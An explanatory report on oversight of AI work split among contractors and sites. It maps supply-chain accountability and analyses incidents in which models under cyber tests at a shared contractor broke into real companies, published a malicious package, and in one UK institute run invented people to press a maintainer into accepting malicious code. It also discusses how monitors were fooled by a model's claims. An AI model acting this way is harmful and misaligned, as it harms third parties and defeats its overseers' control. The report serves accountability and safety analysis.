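# Oversight of sensitive AI development divided among contractors and sites

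## How sensitive AI work is divided and what an overseer needs to see

Many organisations help build an AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and decides how to test and release it. It hires *contractors*, separate organisations that do part of the work, and they may hire *subcontractors*, who have no direct contract with the developer. The work takes place at *sites*, which may be physical or in the cloud and are often in several countries. Some of it is *sensitive work*, meaning training or testing that could cause serious harm if it failed or leaked, such as testing how well a model can attack computer systems.

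Oversight of that work means someone with authority (such as a manager at the developer, a regulator or an outside assessor) can find out what is happening and change it. This is already hard inside one company. When several companies share the work, the overseer first has to learn who is doing it.

### One model, from data to outside tests

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a fair example because the company publishes more than it has to about some steps and very little about others.

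AI development starts with data, which firms such as Scale AI and Mercor find, produce and label for models to learn from. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places these data suppliers and annotators upstream of the developer. The public record does not make clear which of them, if any, sold data for Opus 5. The system card, Anthropic's technical document on the model, has a heading for crowd workers, who are paid to do small pieces of data work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, lists an Irish company, Anthropic Ireland, as the provider. But *Claude Opus 5*, a review by AIAL, a research group that scores such summaries, found that Anthropic describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

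Training needs *compute*, the processing used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip makers and cloud companies supply it. Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Google keeps the TPUs in its own data centres and gives Anthropic access to up to a million of them, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent computing from SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Converge Digest, a trade publication, also lists smaller independent cloud firms and facilities built for Anthropic. These sources describe Anthropic's computing as a whole and don't establish which sites trained Opus 5.

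The model is then tested. A *third-party evaluation* is a test that an organisation other than the developer builds or runs. It takes place in an *evaluation environment*, which consists of the computers, network and simulated targets around the model. Each run produces a *transcript*, a record of what the model wrote and did. Private contractors and public bodies both do some of this testing. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tested Opus 5's cyber skills. It found the model broadly on par with Anthropic's Mythos 5, though modestly worse, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*.

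### Why developers divide the work

AI developers spread their computing across suppliers largely because capacity is scarce. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, counts dense computing capacity with the power and facilities to run it among the most constrained parts of the AI market. Anthropic (2026) cited exponential growth in its customer base as the reason for an April agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity starting in 2027. A company growing that fast gets capacity wherever it can, even from a competitor. Converge Digest also considers Anthropic's use of many suppliers a deliberate way to keep any single cloud company or chip vendor from constraining it.

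Skill and cost explain more of how the data work is divided. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, recall that a single organisation, often a single researcher, once built a predictive model from end to end. Data labelling and curation moved outside first because they took so much labour, and training followed. They see this change as healthy, since firms that specialise get better and cheaper. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, are more critical. They point out that data cleaning and labelling often goes to low-paid, insecure workers in the Global South, and that companies can pick countries where privacy and labour law expose them to less legal risk. Both accounts can be true of the same contract, but the second should worry an overseer more, because choosing countries this way sends work to places where the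 overseer's own powers are likely to be weakest.

Secrecy is another reason to divide the work, because a team or contractor that sees only its own part of a project can leak or copy less. But the same division keeps warnings about risks from reaching the others. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that knowledge of risks stays within individual members of a supply chain, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They do not measure the effect of confidentiality, but it is hard to see how a firm could hide its methods from a partner and still tell that partner everything that might go wrong.

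Outside testers are used to separate testing from development. A developer has a commercial interest in a good result, and an outsider has less of one, although a tester that depends on the developer's fees is less independent financially than organisationally. Several testers may also catch problems that one would miss. Dividing the work can therefore strengthen oversight as well as weaken it, and assessing an arrangement requires looking at what each party can see and do.

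### Four questions

Reed and colleagues start from an assumption, built into most regulation, that the responsible party knows the risks of an activity and can control them. Cobbe and colleagues add what happens afterwards, treating accountability as a mechanism in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or a court, and the forum may impose consequences. Together these ideas yield four questions that apply to both a leak at a data supplier and a test that goes wrong.

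1. Who knew the work was happening? This includes knowing that it was sensitive. A landlord who knows that the machines are busy does not know much.
2. Who held the records? The aim is *auditability*: whether someone who was not present can later establish from records what was run, how it was configured and what happened.
3. Who could stop it? What counts is the practical power to end a run, cut off a model or switch off a machine, and to do so in time.
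4. Who answered for it? Somebody has to explain the failure to a forum that can demand changes or impose a penalty, and has to bear the result.

The last question is the oldest. The difficulty of assigning blame when many people contributed to an outcome is usually called the problem of *many hands*, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. She listed three more barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits for systems that learn from data: developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer, and software firms claim ownership while disclaiming liability. All three can occur within a single company. In a supply chain, a company can also blame a supplier, sometimes correctly.

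### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues introduced the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see who does the work or how. They argue that a company generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with in turn, but may know nothing about those further out. The horizon differs for each participant, and it moves because suppliers change and some chains take shape only as data flows through them.

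A firm that does not know who it may one day have to answer to also does not know what records to keep, about which parts of its work, or in what form, so information is lost long before any investigator arrives. *Know-your-customer checks*, which require a provider to establish who its customer is and sometimes what the customer is doing, help the provider see further along the supply chain, as does technical monitoring of how customers use a service. Cobbe and colleagues expect these measures to add only a step or two.

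Their argument is conceptual, and its main examples are businesses that buy access to a finished model, whereas the chain behind Opus 5 runs from the developer back to its suppliers. The idea also applies to suppliers. *Position is Power* (2025) applies it to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies put before a user's text. When several companies in a row each add a prompt, each sees only its own, but the model responds to the combination.

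### Supply chains as graphs

Hopkins and colleagues model a supply chain as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$. Each node in $V$ is a component, a model or a dataset, together with its owner. An arrow in $E$ from $v_j$ to $v_i$ means that somebody used $v_j$ to make $v_i$, which makes $v_j$ a parent of $v_i$. Parents of parents, and everything further back, are ancestors. If the horizon is $m$, the owner of $v$ knows its ancestors up to $m$ hops away and the arrows among them. Interactions between ancestors further back are *hidden interactions*. For example, if two suppliers three hops back used the same flawed dataset, an owner with $m = 2$ cannot know to look for the flaw.

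The paper compares assembled AI components to a blended soup because they do not stay separate. In its formal model, different combinations of upstream steps can produce final AI models that behave identically, so nobody can recover the steps by examining the final model, however closely. An auditor therefore needs records made during development. The paper also defines *dispersed control*, where an upstream owner makes a change that no downstream adjustment can undo, so the party that suffers the effect cannot stop it.

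The graph covers models and datasets and leaves compute to later work, but it takes little to redraw it with organisations as the nodes. Take a developer with two contractors, one that tests its models and one that supplies training data. The data contractor passes some labelling to a subcontractor. The developer trains on a cloud provider's machines, and the test contractor happens to rent from the same provider. That makes five links. Assume that each party sees only the links it is part of:

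| Party | Links it can see | Links it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own with the test contractor, data contractor and cloud provider | Data contractor–subcontractor; test contractor–cloud provider |
| Test contractor | Its own with the developer and cloud provider | Developer–data contractor; developer–cloud provider; data contractor–subcontractor |
| Data contractor | Its own with the developer and subcontractor | Developer–test contractor; developer–cloud provider; test contractor–cloud provider |
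| Subcontractor | Its own with the data contractor | The other four |
| Cloud provider | Its own with the developer and test contractor | Developer–test contractor; developer–data contractor; data contractor–subcontractor |

(The formal definition is kinder to the developer. With $m = 1$ it would also know the link between the test contractor and the cloud provider, since both are its direct suppliers. In practice a contractor need not mention where it rents its machines.)

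Suppose the test contractor leaves a route open from its evaluation environment to the internet, and the model under test breaks into a stranger's server. The victim traces the attack to an address that belongs to the cloud provider, so the investigation starts there, at the one link in the testing chain that the developer cannot see. The provider knows which customer rented the machine, but doesn't know that the customer was testing somebody else's model on it. It could switch the machine off, but has no reason to until the victim complains. The test contractor can end the run if it notices the break-in, and the developer can withdraw access to the model if the contractor tells it what happened. Whether the developer ever reads the transcript depends on the contract.

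If the leak happened at the subcontractor instead, the developer might learn the subcontractor's name only from the news. The developer can protect itself contractually with a *flow-down clause*, which requires the data contractor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors, but the clause doesn't show the developer who those subcontractors are or what they are doing.

### Mapping the real network

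Cen and colleagues tried to map the real graph, with organisations as nodes. They started from 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Mistral AI, and searched Google for each one's partnerships, deals, investments and similar ties in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract pairs of organisations, and the relationship between them, from each page. After merging duplicate names, they had about 9,700 actors from over 13,000 documents. They dropped actors that appeared fewer than three times and relationships that had ended or were unclear, which left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

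Both measures of concentration use only the number of established ties each company held with other companies. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all companies hold equally many ties and approaches 1 when one company holds them all. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of the companies' shares of ties, and its inverse is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same score.

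| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of the top 10% | Equal companies (1/HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

By this measure, the 740 companies in compute and hardware are as concentrated as a field of about 18. Data is the least concentrated part of the network, but it is still unevenly spread.

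A manual check of 50 random relationships confirmed 45 on every field. Four of the others had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status. This suggests that the links in the map are mostly accurate, but it doesn't show how many are missing. The search design is a bigger problem. The fifteen most connected actors all come from the list of 36 that the search began with, so they are prominent partly because the search started with them. The evidence is better for companies that were not on that list, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC, which came first when suppliers were ranked by how far upstream they sit.

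The links also represent reported relationships, not amounts of money or chips. Cen and colleagues think that weighting them by revenue would probably show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising, which fits the Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share since the end of 2023. But they describe 1/HHI as rising too, which would indicate falling concentration, because 1/HHI measures the effective number of companies.

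The map shows how long ties last, which helps in judging how much companies depend on particular partners. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, and Anthropic and Google in 44. Both pairs are linked by investment and supply at the same time. A cloud company that owns part of its customer can observe it unusually well, but also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the customer.

### Scattered work and shared dependence

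The concentration figures mostly measure how far developers *share a dependence*, meaning that many of them rely on one party. In the graph, this appears as many arrows leaving one node. The figures provide little information about how *scattered* the work is, meaning how many parties a single developer's project runs through, which appears as many arrows arriving at one node. Subcontractors that label data under confidential agreements seldom announce their work, so much of this scattering can't be seen in the figures.

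When work is scattered, a failure may stay small, but no single party holds the whole record and each can plausibly blame another. When developers share a supplier, as competing developers did with the test contractor Irregular, one mistake can affect all of them at once, but the supplier can also notice a pattern that none of its customers could see alone. Control of chips and data centres by a few companies carries the same risk and the same advantage, which is why proposals to track compute start there.

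Opus 5 is an example of both conditions, since Anthropic spreads its computing over several suppliers and each of the large ones also serves Anthropic's competitors. A remedy for one condition can worsen the other. If a regulator told every developer to hire a second tester, a fault at one testing firm would do less damage, but each developer would have another contractor to watch, with its own records and subcontractors.

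## One test contractor used by competing developers

AI developers hire Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the US, to measure how well their models can attack computers. By late July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all broken into real organisations' systems during its tests. The models were told to attack fictional companies inside a simulation, but some of the test machines could reach the internet.

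These were capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their models without some of the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions, to see what the models could do without them. Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours, according to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its own account of the failures.

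### The break-ins and their discovery

The earliest known break-in happened in January, but nobody found it until August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled the machine it was supposed to attack, then tried and failed eight times to abandon the task, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. It then broke into a third party's machine and viewed one person's personal information.

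Three more incidents at Anthropic followed, the earliest in April. The details come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
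- An internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In May, Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems with login details it had guessed or found online, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta, which has disclosed the least, said its model exploited a weakness in a third party's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances", according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model 'hacked' another company's systems during testing*, citing The Information, adds that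 the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal environment.

Judging by the public accounts, neither Irregular nor any of the developers noticed these break-ins while they were happening. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which its models had escaped one of its own test environments and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This led Anthropic to check its own tests. It started on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it sent notices to Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

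OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular on 29 July, and Meta told Gizmodo that it had also learned of its own incident from Irregular. Accounts differ slightly on how Google found out. Irregular informed the company at the end of July, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, but Google says it detected the incidents itself that month, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*.

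| Developer | When the tests ran | How the developer learned | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January; April and later | Its own search of transcripts | 30 July (three incidents); 9 September (a fourth) |
| OpenAI | Date not given | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Date not given | Notice from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | Notice from Irregular, late July, or its own detection | 18 September |

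Google confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to Qazinform, it had considered public disclosure unnecessary because Gemini's safety mechanisms stopped the model. This is a weak reason, since by Google's account Gemini had accessed all three companies' websites before it stopped.

### Who built, prompted and watched the tests

In Anthropic's case, Irregular built the scenarios, chose the names of the fictional companies and provided the network. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic also had the transcripts, so it could find the incidents without Irregular's help. OpenAI's public account relies on Irregular's investigation, which means the contractor was checking its own test and reporting the results to its customer.

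Irregular and Anthropic describe the instructions to the models differently. Irregular emphasises that the model received the addresses on Irregular's own network where it should find the target. Anthropic emphasises that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look. Both descriptions can be accurate, because giving a model addresses doesn't restrict it to them.

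It is less clear why anyone believed the network was closed. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These are different failures, because in a misunderstanding Irregular may have set up the network as it intended while Anthropic assumed something else, whereas a misconfigured network is not what anyone intended. Irregular calls the internet access unintentional, but it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access, and it now plans to document each test's setup with its customers to prevent misunderstandings. Meta blamed only a configuration error by Irregular.

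One plausible explanation is that Irregular ran some tests with internet access and some without, and that no document shared with the customer recorded which tests had it. Anthropic would then have written its prompt on an assumption about internet access. This is a guess, since neither company has published the setup documents or their correspondence.

Anthropic also didn't know the tests themselves very well. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic was still unsure whether publishing a package was the intended solution to the Mythos 5 challenge. Anthropic's direct contractor had built that test, whereas concerns about the accountability horizon usually involve subcontractors several steps away.

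Each of Anthropic's runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene, but the people who could have ended the run weren't watching. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for most evaluations it reviewed only a sample of transcripts, automatically and after the fact. PyPI, which had no connection to the test, did more to contain the damage than either company. Its security system removed the malicious package after about an hour. Mythos 5 was preparing another one when its session timed out.

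### One incident or several

In an account published on 14 August, Irregular argued that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario, and therefore do not describe materially separate incidents. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

These claims conflict if "issue" means the scenario, but they are compatible if it means the open network, which several scenarios could have shared. Irregular's account concentrates on the scenario with the unlucky company name. That scenario explains the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI incidents well, but not why Mythos 5 published a software package or why the internal model looked for other targets. Anthropic says the same partner built the evaluations in all four of its incidents, so these two can't be attributed to another contractor.

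Google's disclosure also fits the single scenario poorly. Irregular describes attacks on one real domain and one case in which a model strayed to a similarly named site. That accounts for two outside sites, but Gemini got into the systems of three companies. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless reported that Irregular confirmed in September that Google's incidents belonged to the same issue. Constantin treats the whole affair as substantially one problem at one supplier. That fairly describes the network fault, but her article also places the incidents in May, which cannot be right for Anthropic's runs in January and April.

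Irregular has never given a total. In early August, when it had already told Google, it declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In its account of 14 August, Irregular also claimed to have waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google stayed silent for another five weeks. Further down, Irregular more accurately wrote of "some of the relevant parties". Confidentiality may well have prevented Irregular from naming Google, but it didn't require Irregular to suggest that every relevant customer had commented.

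Readers can't find the total by adding up the disclosures, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta may have been describing attacks on the same company. The name in the shared scenario matched only one real domain, and none of the three has named a victim. Only Irregular could see the incidents across all its customers, and it had a commercial reason to keep that knowledge private.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made the best version of this criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. He argued that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He also objected that Irregular's account has no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and nothing an outside reader could test. Some of the article's other criticisms are weaker. It reports that Irregular did not say whether it had notified the affected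 third parties, but Irregular did say it had ensured they were notified. It also suggests that Irregular's doubts about manual review may contradict its plan to do more of it, although Irregular had called manual review necessary but insufficient.

### Searching the transcripts

In its July review, Anthropic used an AI agent to help search 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The search found three incidents, which involved six runs because Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company in four of them.

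In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it discovered that the July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A scan of these transcripts revealed the January incident, which brought the count to four incidents and seven runs.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cyberattacks, and training environments. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

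The runs were only partly auditable. The surviving transcripts let Anthropic reconstruct in detail what a model had done seven months earlier, and without them the owner of the machine attacked in January might never have found out. But an audit also requires knowing how each run was configured, and those records were poor. The original fault was a mistaken belief about internet access, and the July review began with the runs Anthropic believed could have had it. A reliable record of each run's network settings would have let Anthropic list the exposed runs directly. Instead, it had to infer the settings from traces in the transcripts, across a collection about 3,400 times larger than the one it started with.

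Anthropic set the standard of "similar or worse severity" for the wider search, and nobody outside the company has published a check of how it applied that standard. In October it disclosed further agent activity on outside websites. This included 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department site, according to two New York Times sources quoted in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026). That activity may have fallen below the severity threshold or outside the search, and the quoted report does not link it to Irregular.

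Using Claude to judge Claude is also risky. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. The 481-million search found that incident, so its method was better in at least this respect. Still, a transcript contains the model's version of events alongside its actions, and a reviewer who trusts that version can reach the wrong conclusion even from a complete record.

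### Why the two rates can't be compared

Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations". Anthropic's July figures were 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The two rates measure different things, so they don't confirm each other.

Anthropic counted its own runs in which it thought internet access was possible, and it didn't indicate that all of these were Irregular's tests. Irregular counted simulations for its customers, but didn't say how many there were, which ones qualify as advanced or what it counts as an incident. If four runs against one company count as one incident, Anthropic's rate halves to 1 in 47,002. The rate can't be updated to include the January run because Anthropic hasn't said how many transcripts were in the set it had missed.

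A bigger problem is that both figures mix faulty tests with sound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contractor runs 100,000 simulations, that 1,000 of them use a faulty scenario, and that eight of those end in an attack on a real company. Over all simulations the rate is

$$\frac{8}{100{,}000} = 0.8 \text{ per } 10{,}000,$$

which would let the contractor claim fewer than 1 in 10,000. In the faulty scenario it is 8 in 1,000, or 1 in 125. A developer deciding whether to run that scenario again needs the higher figure, and only somebody who knows which runs used which configuration can calculate it.

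Even at the lower figure, taken as exactly 1 in 10,000, a contractor that ran 10,000 independent simulations would have about a 63% chance of at least one incident.

### The environment and the model

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning that the models had broadly tried to do what their developer wanted but were misinformed about their surroundings. In September it partly withdrew this judgment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

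Mythos 5's judgement changed the most. Anthropic showed other instances of the model the outputs it had seen during the incident, one at a time and without context, and they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the preceding output to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of samples in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route only when Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, and it still searched for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of samples.

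These experiments are enough to show that a bad network setting is not the whole explanation. In a simulated replica of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the experiments: a Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses in the longer samples, other models graded the results, and the restarted runs could have been influenced by what the model had already done in the original run.

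This matters for deciding who should answer for the break-ins. If the environment was the whole problem, the developer's duty is to manage its supplier better. Irregular argued in August that the shared-name incident showed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, and Google denies that Gemini was misaligned, pointing out that the model stopped by itself. The internal Anthropic model also stopped by itself, but when Anthropic resampled that run, the model continued its attack on most trajectories, and the company concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky. It is encouraging that three Gemini runs stopped, but Google would need to resample them in a similar way to show that they weren't lucky too.

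### What the new practices would have caught

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models after the incidents. It has since resumed them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The tester should isolate the environment from the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation. It should have the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision, and should also confirm that the challenge is solvable. It should state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope, using instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A monitor should watch the run live and, if the model goes out of scope, alert a human and end the exercise.

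Irregular's own lessons overlap with these. It wants shared documentation of each setup, better monitoring of logs, repeated checks on fictional names, and an agreed framework for sharing evidence such as transcripts. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) cites a source who said Irregular had also cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process. Irregular promised a white paper on best practices but gave no publication date.

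On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope and assesses requests for internet access. It would also cover monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification.

A commentary in SC Media for companies that buy AI security tests goes further, proposing that the tester keep a dated record of every run, with the version of the environment, the network policy actually in effect, the permitted targets, the model's safeguards and a reference to the stored evidence. The contract would require the tester to notify a customer of any serious defect in infrastructure used for the customer's tests, even if the defect was found during another customer's test. The customer could also demand that the tester check past runs against the faulty configuration, which the commentary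 calls a retrospective mapping right.

| What went wrong | Measure that bears on it | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The network was open when the developer thought it was closed | Check isolation before every evaluation; document the setup together | Anthropic; Irregular |
| An invented company had a real company's name | Recheck names before each run; state the permitted targets | Irregular; Anthropic |
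| The internal model could not reach its target and looked elsewhere | Confirm beforehand that the challenge is solvable | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 could not abandon a task it had broken | Agree stop conditions | OpenAI |
| Attacks continued for hours | Live monitoring that ends the run | Anthropic |
| The July search missed the January run | Record the effective configuration of each run | SC Media |
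| Customers depended on Irregular to tell them about the fault | Notification by infrastructure; retrospective mapping right | SC Media |

Checking that the test network was isolated would have done the most to prevent these incidents. On a closed network, none of the models could have reached a real company by the open path they used, whatever they believed or intended. The check has to cover every route, because Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the test. A tester who looked only at the machine the model started on could have missed that route.

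The scope instructions are less dependable. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets right before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped 40% of the time. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour run could be thousands of lines back by the time it matters. It would still be better than the original prompts, which contained a false claim about the internet and set no boundary.

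Name checks would help with the incidents that began with a shared name, but Irregular says it typically did such checks already. It missed this domain because the domain was "not widely known". A check that only finds well-known companies is a poor safeguard, since a model with internet access can reach an obscure one just as easily. Repeating the check before every run would catch names that come into real use later, but it wouldn't help if the search was too shallow. As Woodward pointed out, Irregular hasn't said whether the name came into use after its check or its search was too shallow.

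Irregular objects to monitoring mainly because nearly everything in a cyber test looks like an attack, so existing tools flag legitimate behaviour. This is a problem if the monitor has to judge intent. But in a test that should be sealed, any successful connection to the public internet is a fault, and a monitor can detect it from the destination without knowing the model's plan. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours in these incidents. Tests with deliberate internet access are harder to monitor. Irregular defends them because real attackers use the internet, and Anthropic will consider them where it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access in the separate incident it reported in August.

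With the configuration record, Anthropic could have retrieved the January run along with the others in July and notified its victim about six weeks sooner. The record would not have prevented any of the break-ins. It works only if the tester records what the network actually allowed, because a form filled in from the test plan would have read "no internet access" for every one of these runs.

The notification clause would have made little difference to OpenAI, because Irregular warned it two days after hearing from Anthropic. But the clause would protect customers with less influence, who would no longer have to rely on the contractor's goodwill. The retrospective right might have forced Irregular to disclose more, since each customer could have demanded a count of its own affected runs. The public total would still have depended on customers publishing their counts.

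### What outside testing is still good for

Critics have a strong case against Irregular's competence. In Semafor, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet during tests a matter of "basic control measures". In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, said that when safety depends entirely on the test environment holding, the vulnerability lies in that environment and not in the model. Anthropic has since conceded that it had largely relied on this single layer of defence.

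This doesn't mean developers should do all their testing themselves. Anthropic uses outside testers because they offer a wider range of scenarios than it could build alone and an independent assessment. In-house testing has also had problems. When Anthropic reviewed its internal evaluations, it found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. The Hugging Face attack started in OpenAI's own environment.

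Sharing a tester also spread the warning. Anthropic's discovery reached OpenAI in two days because both were Irregular's customers. If each developer had used a different firm, OpenAI, Meta and Google would have had only Anthropic's public post to prompt them, and might have assumed that the problem was Anthropic's alone. They might also have had no problem to discover. But the warning didn't originate with Irregular, which for months didn't see a pattern across developers even though it was best placed to see one.

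Other outside testers may have done better. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This result is preliminary and self-reported, and METR promised a more detailed update.

No authority has publicly called the companies to account for the Irregular break-ins. The Record found no public statement from Irregular or its customers on whether they had notified regulators or whether any victims were considering legal action. Anthropic wrote that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is more than the other developers have offered, but this doesn't settle who would pay for the damage. A company that never noticed the intrusion also depends on the developer or the contractor to tell it about the intrusion before it can complain.

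METR's investigation could provide an independent account of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, with an initial term of eight weeks and wide access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by 5 November, though it has published on other matters at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review, is based solely on the company's internal risk report from August. METR's 5 November report concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes it as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. The agreement covers only Anthropic's incidents, so even a thorough report may leave Irregular's tests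 for OpenAI, Meta and Google without outside examination.

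## Two test failures without a private test contractor

Two other tests went wrong in July 2026 with no private contractor involved, so they are useful to compare with the Irregular break-ins. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one on its own systems. OpenAI ran the other in-house on its own models, which broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's case comes closest to undivided work, since the company owned the models, ran the environment, kept the transcripts and could end the runs. AISI also ran its own environment, but it was testing models built by Anthropic and OpenAI, so the work was divided between a public body and two developers. Neither case involved a commercial tester with an incentive to please customers.

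### AISI's tests with the internet switched on

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

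In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

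Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures are a poor guide to how the models compare. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and later agents found and used what it had left. Some task prompts were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within its scope.

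The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

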